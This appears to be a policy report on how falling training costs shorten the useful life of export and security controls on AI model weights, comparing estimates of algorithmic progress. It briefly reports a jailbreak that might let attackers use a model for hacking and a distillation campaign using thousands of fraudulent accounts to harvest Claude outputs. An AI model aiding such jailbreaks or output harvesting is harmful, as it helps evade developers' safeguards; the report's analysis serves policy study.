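# Falling training costs and how long controls on AI model weights stay useful

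## What weight-based controls protect and how training gets cheaper

Weight-based controls are legal or treaty duties that apply to a particular trained AI model. They require whoever holds the model to secure it, to get a licence before exporting it, or to keep it from anyone else altogether. They protect the model's weights, a file of numbers, to stop rivals, hostile governments or criminals from doing what the model makes possible. But training a model of a given ability takes less money and computation each year, so someone who never sees the file can eventually produce another that does the same work. How long a control stays useful depends largely on how quickly that happens.

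### Weights, training and running

A current AI model is a very large mathematical function, and its weights are the adjustable numbers inside it. Researchers at RAND, an American policy institute, describe them as the learnable parameters that encode a model's core capabilities. To train a model, engineers start with more or less random weights, feed in a piece of training data, measure how far the output is from the desired one, shift each weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error, and repeat the cycle an enormous number of times. Article II of the draft treaty on the website of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* defines a training run as any computational process that optimizes an AI's parameters, including later rounds such as fine-tuning and reinforcement learning.

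Running a model doesn't change its weights. The computer uses these fixed numbers to turn a question into an answer, which costs a tiny fraction of what training did. This makes weights worth stealing, because anyone with the file and suitable hardware can run the model without paying to train it.

Training compute is counted in FLOP, or floating-point operations, which are the additions, multiplications and similar steps that a training run performs. FLOP is a total, while chip speed is measured in FLOP per second. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) illustrates the range with two models. OpenAI's GPT-4 was the first model whose training passed 10^25 FLOP, or ten trillion trillion operations, and it reportedly cost up to $100 million. The protein-structure model AlphaFold needed only about 10^20. Chips can do arithmetic at different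 levels of precision, and less precise arithmetic takes fewer computing resources, so a legal count has to specify which precision it uses. The draft treaty uses the higher of the equivalent in 16-bit operations and the raw total in whatever format the developer used.

American frontier laboratories have traditionally kept their finished weights private, running the models on their own servers and selling access through programming interfaces, according to *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026). These are closed-weight models. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the file, and anyone can run it directly. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) starts from the point that developers lose control of weights once they publish them, so most weight-based duties make sense only for closed weights.

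The main duties are these:

- A security duty obliges the holder to protect the weights against theft. RAND's researchers have set out what such protection would take, as a recommendation and not as law.
- An export-licence duty obliges the holder to get government permission before sending the weights abroad or, in some versions, before passing them to someone else in the same country.
- A non-transfer duty forbids handing the weights over at all, with no licence to apply for.
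- A declaration duty obliges a developer or a state to report what it trains. Under *Article IV* of the same draft treaty, an international agency could monitor declared training runs and ask for checkpoints, which are saved copies of the weights, up to and including the final model.

### The guarded object and the feared capability

An episode from June 2026 shows how far apart the object and the capability can lie. The US Commerce Department told Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, that it needed a licence to export, re-export or transfer two of them, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. According to an essay on the blog of the Harvard Law Review, the letter clearly targeted the models themselves and did not mention individual outputs. Yet the worry behind it concerned an ability. Officials had heard of a jailbreak, a way around a model's safeguards, that might let attackers use Fable 5 for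 hacking. No weights had gone anywhere. As Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, observes, the weights of American frontier models stay in the United States while companies sell their capabilities worldwide through the cloud. Anthropic switched both models off on 12 June, and the department lifted the controls on 30 June, as Gokkoyun (2026) reported in *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*. (An earlier American plan to put model weights as such on the export-control list came to nothing. The Commerce Department never enforced the rule that contained it and, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), rescinded it that November.)

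So a capability can spread without the weights being transferred. A separately trained model can also develop the same capability, since two models with entirely different weights may be equally good at finding flaws in software. A rival who wants a guarded model's capabilities has three ways to get them.

The quickest route is to copy the weights, through theft, a leak, or a download if the developer has published them. The copy is exact and needs no training. Weight-based controls exist to block this route.

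Distillation means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. It requires only the stronger model's answers, so a duty to secure or license the weights does not cover it. Developers often distill their own models to make smaller and cheaper versions. The research institute Epoch AI cites an early case, DistilBERT, which kept 97% of the original model's capabilities with about 3% of the original's training computation. Rivals can do the same without permission. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three Chinese laboratories, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using roughly 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. It argues that a competitor can gain powerful capabilities this way in a fraction of the time and cost of developing them independently. Anthropic is an interested party, and the number of exchanges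 does not show how much the three laboratories' models improved. Developers can also make distillation harder. In October 2026 Anthropic said that, by its own measurement, new safeguards had cut the data distillers extract by 90% to 99%, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks*.

Independent training is the slowest route. The rival gathers data, rents or buys chips, and trains an equivalent model from scratch. Controls on the original weights cannot prevent this, however well a government enforces them.

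For that reason, the useful life of a control is best defined by independent training. The shelf life of a model's weights is the time from the model's completion until a given rival can train an equivalent without them. The same weights may have a shelf life of months against a large state-backed laboratory and of many years against a small criminal group. Shelf life is the longest that even perfect security can protect against a given rival. Theft can end that protection sooner, and distillation may bring a rival close to the original well before it could have done so alone.

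### A model of falling training costs

Pilz, Heim and Brown supply the simplest account of why shelf lives end. Their model has two steps. A developer spends i dollars on training. Hardware turns the dollars into a budget of b operations, and the rate of exchange is a function they call f_h, for hardware price performance:

b = f_h(i)

Algorithms then turn operations into performance p through a second function, f_a, for algorithmic efficiency:

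p = f_a(b)

Put one inside the other and performance depends on money alone:

p = f_a(f_h(i))

The combined function, f_c, is compute investment efficiency. Performance here means an objective measure, such as a language model's error in predicting text it has not seen. Capability means what a model can do in the world, such as solving programming problems. The distinction matters for controls because performance improves smoothly, while capabilities may appear abruptly and are harder to foresee.

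Both functions rise over time. f_h rises because the same money buys more operations each year. The graphics processors that developers use for machine learning have doubled in operations per dollar about every two years. f_a rises because methods improve, so the same number of operations yields a better model. An increase in either function raises f_c, so f_c is higher next year than this year at every level of spending. This has two consequences.

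One effect, the access effect, is that the minimum cost of training a model to a given level of performance falls over time. Pilz and colleagues give the example of training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard test, which cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. OpenAI's language model GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million in 2020, and two years later the company Mosaic claimed to match it for a tenth of the price.

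The other is the performance effect. A given amount of spending buys better performance than before, because the same curve has also moved up.

As a rough example, suppose a training run of 10^25 operations costs $100 million, the number of operations a dollar buys doubles over two years, and better methods halve the operations required every nine months, the rate one analysis found for image recognition. After two years, matching the original performance takes about one-sixth of the operations, and each operation costs half as much, so the run costs about $8 million. A developer who still spends $100 million gets what would have cost nearly $1.3 billion at the start. The rate for language models is separate and much less certain. Epoch AI puts it at several-fold a year, with very wide error bars. The calculation assumes that better methods save the same share of computation in small and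 large runs, which may well be false.

Tucker, Anderljung and Dafoe (2020) introduced both effects for data, before they were applied to computation, in *Social and Governance Implications of Improved Data Efficiency*, which examines what would happen if machine learning came to need fewer examples. Their derivation also works for computation. Let f(d) be the performance that a quantity of data d yields, and assume that more data always helps. Suppose an improvement makes d examples work as well as some larger number g(d) did before. Performance with the same data is now f(g(d)), which is greater than f(d). This is the performance effect. If g is continuous, there is also some smaller quantity d′ for which g(d′) is still at least d, so the old performance is available from less data. This is the access effect. Both effects follow from the inequality g(d) > d, so an improvement available to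 everyone produces both unless something else limits performance.

### Three actors and one capability

Pilz and colleagues compare what three hypothetical kinds of developer gain as training gets cheaper. The large compute investor spends heavily to advance the frontier. The secondary actor has a substantial budget but does not try to lead, like a big company that adds AI tools to its products. The compute-limited actor is an individual, an academic or a small collective. They also imagine a "Capability X" that appears once a model passes a certain level of performance.

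At first, no one can train a model with Capability X. After one round of efficiency gains the large investor can, after a second the secondary actor can, and after a third the individual can. If X is dangerous and the large investor's weights are guarded, those controls stay useful against the secondary actor from the first round until the second, and against the individual until the third. By the third round, though, the large investor has moved far beyond X, because the same efficiency gains have also improved its own models.

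This account makes three simplifications, each of which the paper relaxes. First, it holds every budget constant, whereas AI companies' investment rose thirtyfold between 2013 and 2021, mostly among the largest spenders. Higher spending by a leader means its models take longer to match, while higher spending by a rival shortens that time. Second, it gives everyone the same algorithms. In practice, the leading companies have become more secretive. OpenAI described the architecture, data and methods of GPT-2 in 2019 but disclosed almost nothing of the kind about GPT-4 in 2023. Unpublished methods keep weight controls useful for longer, until staff change jobs or somebody else has the same idea. Third, it assumes actors can use only the models they train themselves, which leaves out theft and publication. When Meta released the weights of its Llama 2 model in 2023, others could use the model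 without waiting for the access effect to bring the cost of training a comparable one within their budgets.

A large training run is also a hard engineering problem, and a rival with money and chips may still lack the people to solve it. Some dangerous abilities, however, may need little computation. Pilz and colleagues name specialised biological tools as a possible case, and compare them to AlphaFold, which took only 10^20 FLOP to train. Compute requirements for such models would barely have to fall for the access effect to put them within more actors' reach.

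The leader's advantage can also shrink. Some tasks have a performance ceiling. For example, programs have read handwritten digits with over 99% accuracy since the early 2000s, and a larger budget now brings almost no improvement. Near a ceiling, the performance effect fades while the access effect continues, so the laggards catch up. Tucker and colleagues caution against declaring a ceiling too soon, since a small gain in accuracy may be a large gain in reliability. A system that succeeds 99% of the time completes an average of 99 tasks before its first failure, and raising its success rate to 99.9% increases that number about tenfold, to 999.

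Because of the access effect, guarding the original weights no longer keeps Capability X from a rival once that rival can train its own model with X, whatever the leader has built since. The performance effect may still keep the leader ahead, but how much that helps depends on the harm in question. A lasting lead is valuable in itself when the stakes lie in being better than an opponent, as in much of the competition among firms and states. If the fear is that someone will have X at all, the lead helps only if stronger models can defend against weaker ones. They might in computer security, by finding and repairing flaws first. Pilz and colleagues doubt it for biology, since even a very capable protein model may not easily find a cure for an agent that somebody designed with a lesser one. In that case, the outcome depends almost entirely on how much time passes between the large investor's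 first success and the secondary actor's.

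## How fast the compute needed for a given capability falls

Computing hardware gets cheaper slowly and fairly predictably, but the number of operations needed to train a model of a given ability falls much faster, at a rate nobody knows well. Estimates for language models run from about threefold to about sixtyfold a year. A rival training a year later would need a third of the original compute at the low estimate and less than 2% at the high one. The estimates differ partly because data is thin and partly because people measure different things under the same name.

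### Catch-up progress and frontier progress

"Algorithmic progress" can mean either of two rates. Catch-up progress is the factor by which the minimum compute needed to reach an already achieved capability falls each year. If a leading laboratory reaches some level of capability with 10^25 FLOP and another developer reaches it a year later with 10^24, catch-up progress was tenfold. Frontier progress is the yearly gain in the capability that leading developers can get from a given amount of compute.

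How long controls on a model's weights stay useful depends on catch-up progress, which is how fast the compute needed to reach a given capability falls. This is because a rival only has to match the guarded model's capability, however far ahead the leader has moved.

Catch-up progress is also easier to observe because it concerns models that exist. Measuring frontier progress requires estimating a counterfactual, such as how good a 2020 model would have been if its developer had used a hundred times more compute. Researchers usually estimate this by training a series of small models and extrapolating.

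Either rate can be faster. Followers know the target is reachable, and they can use the leader's model, or another strong one, to produce training data. But at the frontier, extra compute may bring sharply diminishing returns, which would make better methods more valuable there than anywhere else.

### From a yearly factor to a halving time

Suppose the requirement falls by a factor g each year. A capability that took C operations at the start takes C / g^t after t years. The requirement has halved when g^t = 2, which gives

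halving time in months = 12 × ln 2 / ln g

| Yearly factor g | Halving time | Compute still needed after a year |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7.6 months | 33% |
| 10 | 3.6 months | 10% |
| 16 | 3.0 months | 6% |
| 60 | 2.0 months | 1.7% |

The estimates look closer together as halving times because the formula uses a logarithm. The highest factor in the table is twenty times the lowest, but the halving times differ by less than a factor of four. The formula also assumes a steady rate, which the data can't confirm over periods as short as a few months.

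### Lines through the cheapest models

The most direct way to measure catch-up progress takes three facts about each model: its release date, an estimate of its training compute and a score for its ability. The analyst then works through these steps:

1. Pick a level of ability, such as a score of 30 on some index.
2. List the models that reach it, in order of release.
3. Keep the first model, and after it only those that used less compute than every earlier one.
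4. Plot the logarithm of compute against the date for the models that remain, and fit a straight line.
5. Read off the slope. If the line drops by s powers of ten a year, the yearly factor is 10^s.

The analyst repeats this at other levels and combines the slopes.

An early estimate comes from Hernandez and Brown, who in 2020 studied the compute needed to match AlexNet, a 2012 image-recognition program, on the ImageNet test. According to *Continued AI Scaling Requires Repeated Efficiency Doublings* (2026), they found that this compute halved every 16 months between 2012 and 2019, which is a factor of only about 1.7 a year.

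Aaron Scher's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (Machine Intelligence Research Institute, 2025) gives a far higher figure for language models from 2023 to 2025. Scher took training compute from Epoch AI's database, after correcting some entries, and measured capability with the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which at the time averaged ten tests. He could fit trend lines for the compute needed to reach twelve scores, from 5 to 60 in steps of five. Their median slope corresponds to a 16-fold fall each year. A weighted mean of the slopes, which gave no weight to the top three scores because only two models defined each line, corresponds to a 57-fold fall, which he rounds to 60.

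The separate slopes range from about 2 times a year at level 50 to about 30,000 times a year at level 45. The level-45 line starts with xAI's Grok 3. About a week later, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached the same level with perhaps a tenth of the compute. The steep drop mostly reflects a difference that already existed between the two companies, although Scher found that the line was still very steep without Grok 3. The same problem arises with OpenAI's GPT-5, which came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4, performed about as well and used around a fifth of the compute. If that fivefold drop repeated every month, the rate would be 5^12, or more than 200 million times a year.

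Two other features of the method push its results upwards. It uses the lowest compute estimate at each point, so a mistakenly low estimate tends to end up on the line. An early version of Scher's analysis gave a fall of about 200 times a year because of a couple of such errors. The lines for the four lowest levels also start with GPT-4, which scored 21.5. Weaker models had probably reached at least the lowest of those levels with less compute before GPT-4, but they lacked either a score or a compute estimate.

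Scher checked the trend against two models from the Chinese company Alibaba. Qwen2.5-72B took about 8.6 × 10^24 FLOP to train. Seven and a half months later, Qwen3-30B-A3B performed better with about 7.8 × 10^23 FLOP, one-eleventh as much, which is equivalent to a nearly 50-fold reduction per year. This shows that the compute needed can fall very fast within one company, though Scher chose these models partly because both were near the frontier of efficiency when they came out.

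According to MIRI's summary, his best guess after taking earlier work into account is 20 times a year for the next year (80% interval 2 to 200), rather than 60.

### Statistical models of compute, date and score

The alternative is to fit an equation relating capability, compute and time to all the models at once, then derive the rate from the fitted parameters. This uses more data, but the estimate's accuracy depends on choosing the right equation.

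*Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, a 2024 paper led by Anson Ho of Epoch AI, is the standard example. It covers 2012 to 2023 and considers only pre-training, the long first stage in which a language model learns to predict text. The measure of ability is the loss L, the model's error at that task, and the equation is

L = E + A / (N q_N)^α + B / (D q_D)^β

N is the number of weights and D is the amount of training data. E is the error that would remain even with unlimited weights and data, and A, B, α and β are constants to fit. The q terms represent the quality of methods, since better methods make each weight or piece of data count for more. The paper assumes that both q terms grow exponentially over time. It estimates that the compute needed for a given loss fell by a factor of about three each year. An updated calculation gives a 95% interval of 1.5 to 64 for that factor.

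For several years, the usual estimate in policy discussions was that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of three each year. That estimate leaves out everything developers do after pre-training, including the training that teaches models to reason at length before answering. It is also based on how well models predict text, whereas a government that guards weights worries about what a model can do.

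Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, replaced loss with scores on practical tests. No single test covers the whole period, since the early ones became too easy and the later ones were too hard for early models. They therefore placed models and tests on one scale. If model m has capability C_m, and test b has difficulty D_b and slope α_b, the predicted score is

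score = σ(α_b (C_m − D_b))

where σ is an S-shaped curve that runs from 0% to 100%. A model whose capability equals the test's difficulty gets 50%. Fitting this to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 tests gives every model a capability number, even when two models never took the same test. The March 2023 version of GPT-4 gets 1.60 and GPT-5 gets 2.65.

They then relate capability to training compute F:

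C_m = k ln F + b

Here k is the gain from more compute and b is the quality of the methods. To find k, they compare models only within a family that one developer trained by the same recipe at different sizes, because differences in ability there should come from compute alone. They then use k to calculate b for each model and measure how much b rises in a year, Δb. That rise cuts the compute needed for the same capability by a factor of e^(Δb/k). Their averages are 0.168 for k and 0.297 for Δb, so the compute needed falls by a factor of about six each year.

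This calculation relies on three families with four models each, all from Meta:

| Family used to find k | k | Δb per year | Yearly factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA | 0.18 | 0.30 | 5 |
| LLaMA 2 | 0.20 | 0.26 | 4 |
| LLaMA 3.1 | 0.12 | 0.40 | 20 |

A small change in k makes a large difference because k is in the denominator of an exponent. If compute does less to raise capability, more of the improvement must come from better methods. Ho and colleagues are suspicious of the LLaMA 3.1 result but had no strong reason to leave it out. The full range is 1 to 50.

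The estimate of six is based on the most capable models over time. Tracking the models with the highest b instead, meaning those with the best methods regardless of size, raises the central estimate to nine, with a range of 3 to 40. The second estimate is more relevant to how long controls on weights stay useful, because a rival trying to match an old model cheaply would copy the most efficient method it could find.

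Their appendix reports results from several other approaches. Estimating k from all models at once gives only 2.7 to 3.5 times a year. That is probably too low, because newer models tend to have both more compute and better methods, and the fit attributes some of the gains from better methods to compute. An ordinary regression of capability on compute and date gives 20 times a year, with an interval of 7 to 40. The line-fitting method gives 2 to 400 across ten overlapping bands of capability, with a median of about 10.

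Ho and colleagues consider the lines less reliable because each has so few points. Scher replies that a value of k from twelve Meta models is also based on little data. Both are right. The middle estimates from the two methods are within a factor of about three of each other, which is more informative than either method's error bars.

### When laboratories are not equally good

The 2024 equation falsely assumes that the quality of methods depends only on the date, as if every laboratory in a given year trained equally well. *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* (Whitfill, 2025) shows how this assumption can distort the estimated rate.

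He simplifies the equation to its data term and adds ε, the amount by which a laboratory's methods are better or worse than the average for the time. Taking logarithms gives

ln L = ln B − β ln D − β_year (Y − Y_0) − βε

where Y is the year and Y_0 the starting year. The rate of progress is β_year / β. The analyst can't see ε, and that does no harm if ε is unrelated to the size of the dataset D. But developers choose how much data and compute to use after they have learned how good their methods are. If laboratories with weak methods compensate with more data, large datasets look less useful than they are. The fitted β comes out too low and the rate of progress too high. If the best laboratories also have the largest datasets, the error runs the other way.

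Whitfill doesn't know which of these holds, but he offers one piece of evidence for overstatement. Experiments that hold methods fixed put β at around 0.37, while the 2024 paper's estimate is around 0.04, so progress may be overstated by a factor of about nine. Dividing the logarithm of the whole threefold annual rate by nine would leave the compute needed falling by only about 11% a year, with a halving time of nearly six years. He calls the comparison a first pass because the two numbers could differ for many other reasons, and the 2024 paper attributes the gap to the scale of the models in its data. In his simulations with a true rate of 45% a year, the method's estimates ranged from 16.5% to 93% as the correlation between ε and data went from 0.5 to −0.5.

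The criticism applies to some degree to almost every estimate from existing models. One partial remedy is to estimate k within model families, as Ho and colleagues do, and another is to estimate the differences between developers directly. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) did the latter in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, using 809 models from October 2022 to March 2025. Their regression explains each model's score on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, by its training compute, release period and developer. They attribute the remaining variation to the individual model.

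Microsoft's models needed about one-sixtieth of the compute that small developers' models needed for the same score. Even within one company and period, a model at the 90th percentile of compute efficiency was 41 times as efficient as one at the 10th. Progress common to all developers reduced the compute needed for a given score by a factor of 7.5 between early 2023 and late 2024, or a factor of roughly 3.5 a year.

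Mertens and colleagues also report how far the least compute needed for a modest MMLU-Pro score fell. Among major developers it fell 50-fold. If that took from January 2023 to the end of the data, it averaged about six times a year, and more if it happened sooner. With small developers included, the fall was close to 8,000-fold, or several tens of times a year. The same dataset therefore yields low, middling and very high rates, depending on whether one follows the average developer, the best of the large companies or the single cheapest model anywhere. (The regression leaves out reasoning models, and the compute figures for some of the largest closed models are outside estimates.)

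Strictly, catch-up progress is how fast the smallest amount of training compute any model has used to reach a given capability falls. But the model that used the least compute to reach a score on one test may have done so through luck or specialisation, and a state that wants a general equivalent of a guarded model can't count on repeating that. The rate for the best large developers is a safer guide to what a capable rival could do.

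### Shah's objections and a forecast

Rohin Shah, a Google DeepMind researcher and co-author of *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, challenged Scher's result in a public exchange, starting with the choice of models. He thought that two of them, Meta's Llama 3.1-405B and xAI's Grok 3, drove the high figure, since many people believe that their developers used a lot of compute to make up for inefficient methods. A model trained inefficiently is easy to match with less compute. Shah suggested estimating separate rates for catching up with models like these and for catching up with GPT, Claude or Gemini.

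When Scher reran the analysis without the two models, the weighted mean fell from 57 to 44 and the median stayed at 16. He also pointed out that the slopes are still 16 to 26 times a year at levels 30, 35 and 40, where neither model appears. Shah accepted that his claim had been wrong, but he thought the mean had dropped a lot for the loss of two points, so he preferred the median. The rerun weakens the estimate of 60 more than the estimate of 16.

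Another objection was that the results vary widely. Slopes range from 1.15 times a year to quadrillions of times a year, depending on which compute estimates are included, and Shah saw this as a sign that the method is unreliable. Scher replied that he didn't trust any particular number, but that most of the results, though noisy, were above the three times a year he used to believe. Shah agreed that three is too low for catch-up progress.

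Shah also argued that newer models score better partly because developers tune them to well-known tests, and because test questions leak into training data over time. Either would make a small recent model look more capable than it is. Scher accepted this as a limitation. Ho and colleagues had looked for such tuning by comparing capability estimates from tests that leading laboratories advertise with estimates from tests they don't. The estimates were 0.12 units higher on the advertised tests, equivalent to about a fifth of the frontier's annual advance of roughly 0.55 units, and the difference was not statistically significant. This is mildly reassuring about models in general, but it doesn't show whether the small, efficient models that determine Scher's lines are tuned more heavily than the rest.

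Their last disagreement was over reasoning models, which write out long chains of intermediate steps before they answer. These models can do well with less training because they use more computation on each answer, so part of the cost has moved from training to running. In Scher's own pair of Qwen models, the newer one took a tenth of the training compute but wrote about seven times as much text to complete the index, which he estimates cost about $38 instead of $3.40. Shah thinks training compute used to be a good proxy for the total cost of a capability but no longer is. Scher thinks the running cost seldom matters for dangerous uses, and cites a study in which a language model produced working software exploits for about $24 each.

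The right measure depends on the harm a control is meant to prevent. A small group that needs only a few successful answers can easily afford an extra $35, so the fall in training compute is the relevant measure. A state that wants to run millions of copies would have to pay the higher running cost every day, so Scher's rates overstate how quickly it could afford an equivalent model.

Shah and Scher ended by forecasting how little training compute would be needed to score 65 on the index a year after DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp. That model, released on 29 September 2025, scored 65.9 after about 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP of training. Shah's central estimate was 3 × 10^23 FLOP, with an 80% interval from 6 × 10^22 to 10^24, or about a 13-fold fall with a range of roughly 4 to 63. Scher's was 1.9 × 10^23 FLOP, a 20-fold fall with a range of 2 to 200. Their forecasts were much closer than their argument suggested,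 although Shah expected this measure to overstate true catch-up progress.

The date has passed, but the result is hard to establish because Artificial Analysis has since changed the tests behind its index, so a 65 on the present version is not equivalent to a 65 in 2025. A fair check would require running small recent models on the old version's ten tests, finding the one that reached 65 with the least training compute, and comparing its compute with DeepSeek's. Even then, the result would depend partly on estimates, because many developers don't publish their training compute. Without such a check, the forecasts show only what two well-informed people believed and can't confirm either rate.

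### The range the evidence supports

Anson Ho reviewed most of this evidence in a newsletter for Epoch AI in February 2026. He conceded that Whitfill's criticism of Ho's own 2024 paper was potentially devastating, but still thought the compute needed was likely falling several-fold a year, because different approaches and individual cases both support that rate. For example, OpenAI's small open-weight model gpt-oss-20b took about as much training compute as GPT-3 but does far better on MMLU, an older and easier version of MMLU-Pro. He put the improvement at 2 to 5 times a year. When he also allowed for post-training, his best guess for the overall rate was 10 times a year, with an 80% interval of 2 to 50.

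Other publications from 2026 have not narrowed the range of estimates much. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives a decline by a factor of 2 to 6 a year, which it takes from a 2024 study. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments might restrain advanced AI, cites a range of 3 to 60, which is not a new measurement either.

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) gives a lower figure, pooling four estimates into a rate of about 2.5 times a year (0.92 in natural-log units), with a range of roughly 1.5 to 7.5. But the estimate Tadepalli treats as primary measures how much compute open-weight models use when run to reach a fixed score on a set of graduate-level science questions. That suits his question, which is how many automated researchers a given stock of chips could support. It is only indirect evidence of how long controls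 on model weights stay useful, because a rival without an equivalent model must train one before running it. His figure is a reason for caution about the highest estimates, and he notes that existing estimates of efficiency progress differ by an order of magnitude.

For catch-up progress that includes post-training, the central estimates are fairly close together. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* finds that the compute needed falls by a factor of 6 to 10 a year by its main methods and 20 by simple regression. Scher's median is 16, and Shah's forecast implied about 13. These estimates draw on many of the same models and on Epoch AI's figures for training compute, so a shared error would affect them all. The averages near 60 depend too heavily on a few steep trend lines to be a central estimate. The estimate of 3 times a year is probably too low because it leaves out post-training and tracks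 text prediction rather than useful ability.

A reasonable estimate is that the compute needed for a given capability falls about 10-fold a year. The rate is most likely between 5-fold and 20-fold, which means the requirement halves every three to five months. Rates as low as 2-fold and as high as 50-fold are possible. All the measurements of training compute stop in 2025, so applying them to later models assumes that the trend has continued.

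Many of the low-compute models in these datasets may have learned from the outputs of stronger ones. This process, called distillation, is separate from the independent training that defines shelf life, and a rival without access to a stronger model might progress more slowly. Scher includes distilled models because developers will normally use whatever models exist. Ho and colleagues excluded those they could identify, and including them lowered the estimate only from about six times a year to about five. But developers often don't say whether they distilled a model, so the comparison can't show how fast progress would be without distillation.

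## Where the savings come from and which rivals can use them

If the compute needed for a given capability falls tenfold a year, it falls a millionfold in six years. OpenAI's GPT-2 and the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart, and Anson Ho, writing in Epoch AI's newsletter, doubts that their designs differ enough to explain a factor of a million. Both are Transformers, the type of neural network behind today's language models, and DeepSeek-V3 mostly refines the parts. Much of the saving must come from other sources, such as better data, the training that follows pre-training, or training on the outputs of stronger models. Some methods also save far more in large training runs than in small ones, so a rival can copy a published method but may lack the compute to benefit from it. It also can't learn from a stronger model it has no access to.

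### Testing methods one at a time

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to account for the saving component by component. They trained a tiny Transformer with 3.6 million weights, replaced modern components with older ones, and measured how much more compute the altered model needed to reach the same error. Most components made little difference. An older activation function, which sets how strongly each unit in the network responds, raised the compute needed by 17%. An older way of encoding word order raised it by 44%. The largest increases from any single component were just under twofold.

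The savings also overlapped. Multiplying the separate effects of four components suggested that a modern Transformer should be 3.43 times as efficient as a 2017-style one, but it was actually 1.33 times as efficient. Gundlach and colleagues suspect that components work best with others of their own generation, so an old component does more harm in a modern model than in an old one.

Rivals can use these methods without a leader's help because researchers have published all of them. But at this scale, all the methods together, including the move to Transformers, account for less than a tenfold saving. Ho's 2024 paper had estimated a 22,000-fold saving between 2012 and 2023.

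### Savings that grow with the training run

Gundlach and colleagues found much larger savings when they varied the size of the training run. Before the Transformer, leading language models were LSTMs, networks that read text in sequence and carry a running memory forward. The researchers trained both types at a range of sizes and fitted the same kind of curve to each:

L − 1.9 = A / C^α

L is the model's error at predicting text, 1.9 is the error that no amount of training would remove, and C is training compute. A is a constant, and α sets how quickly the error falls as compute grows. The fitted α was 0.093 for the modern Transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM.

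Suppose a Transformer trained with C operations performs as well as an LSTM trained with G × C. Setting the two errors equal and solving for G gives

G ∝ C^(0.093/0.067 − 1) ≈ C^0.39

Because the exponents differ, the Transformer's advantage, G, grows by a factor of about 2.4 with each tenfold increase in compute. The Transformer is therefore a scale-dependent innovation, meaning it saves a larger share of compute the more compute a developer uses.

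The "Chinchilla" correction of 2022 is another source of savings. Developers have to divide their compute between a larger model and more training data. Influential advice from 2020 was to spend most of any increase in compute on a larger model, but the 2022 work showed that model size and data should grow in proportion. Following the old advice wasted little compute in small runs and a great deal in large ones.

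The table shows how the gain over an LSTM grows with compute. The figure for 10^18 FLOP comes from Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026), which estimates what the gain would have been if developers had never used more compute than that.

| Training compute | Gain over an LSTM | What the gain includes | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^15 FLOP | 6.3 times | Modern Transformer | Experiment |
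| 3 × 10^16 FLOP | 26 times | Modern Transformer | Experiment |
| 10^18 FLOP | 155 times | All innovations in the analysis | Extrapolation |
| 2 × 10^23 FLOP | 21,400 times | All innovations in the analysis | Extrapolation |

The switch from LSTMs to early Transformers contributes a factor of 846 to the 21,400-fold gain, and the Chinchilla correction contributes a factor of nearly 10. Together they account for 91% of the gain on a logarithmic scale, where successive multipliers add.

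The figure for 2 × 10^23 FLOP warrants a lot of caution because it depends on extending the curves by at least five orders of magnitude, which Ho calls heroic. The experiments ran from about 10^13 to 10^18 FLOP, and those on LSTMs stopped below 10^17. If the gain at 10^23 FLOP is about 20,000-fold, an LSTM would need about 2 × 10^27 FLOP to match the Transformer, and nobody has trained an LSTM with anywhere near that much compute.

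Small errors in the exponents also grow over such a distance. In a sensitivity check, Gundlach and colleagues held the curve fixed at 10^16 FLOP and changed the gap between the exponents by a quarter in either direction. Their estimate of 3,360-fold for 2023 then ranged from 485 to 35,860. They also concede that LSTMs might scale well with better settings, since researchers have put far more effort into tuning large Transformers. In earlier work, one study of speech models found that Transformers scale better than LSTMs, while another comparison found little difference in how the two benefit from extra data. The Transformer's advantage probably grows with scale, but nobody knows how large it is at the frontier.

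Mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their weights for each piece of text, may also belong on the list of scale-dependent innovations. Gundlach and colleagues count them as a constant twofold saving, but Forethought cites two other studies that found the saving grows with compute. One estimated a 7-fold saving at 10^22 FLOP, and the other a 20-fold saving at 10^20 FLOP.

### Better data

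In *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025), Beren Millidge argues that people credit algorithms with gains that mostly came from better training data. His main example is Alibaba's Qwen3, which he considers practically identical to Meta's Llama 2 in architecture and training set-up but vastly better in performance. Meta trained Llama 2 mostly on ordinary web pages, while Alibaba trained Qwen3 on large amounts of synthetic data (text that AI models generate for training), including mathematics, code and multiple-choice questions. Millidge also notes that Scale AI and Surge AI, which sell human-made training data, each had revenue of around $1 billion, mostly from large AI laboratories as far as he could tell.

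Ho thinks the point about synthetic data and distillation is the strongest part of this argument, but he isn't fully convinced, because some studies that tried to exclude distilled models still found very fast progress. He still thinks data explains recent gains better than scale-dependence does, since capabilities kept improving during a year when training compute grew little.

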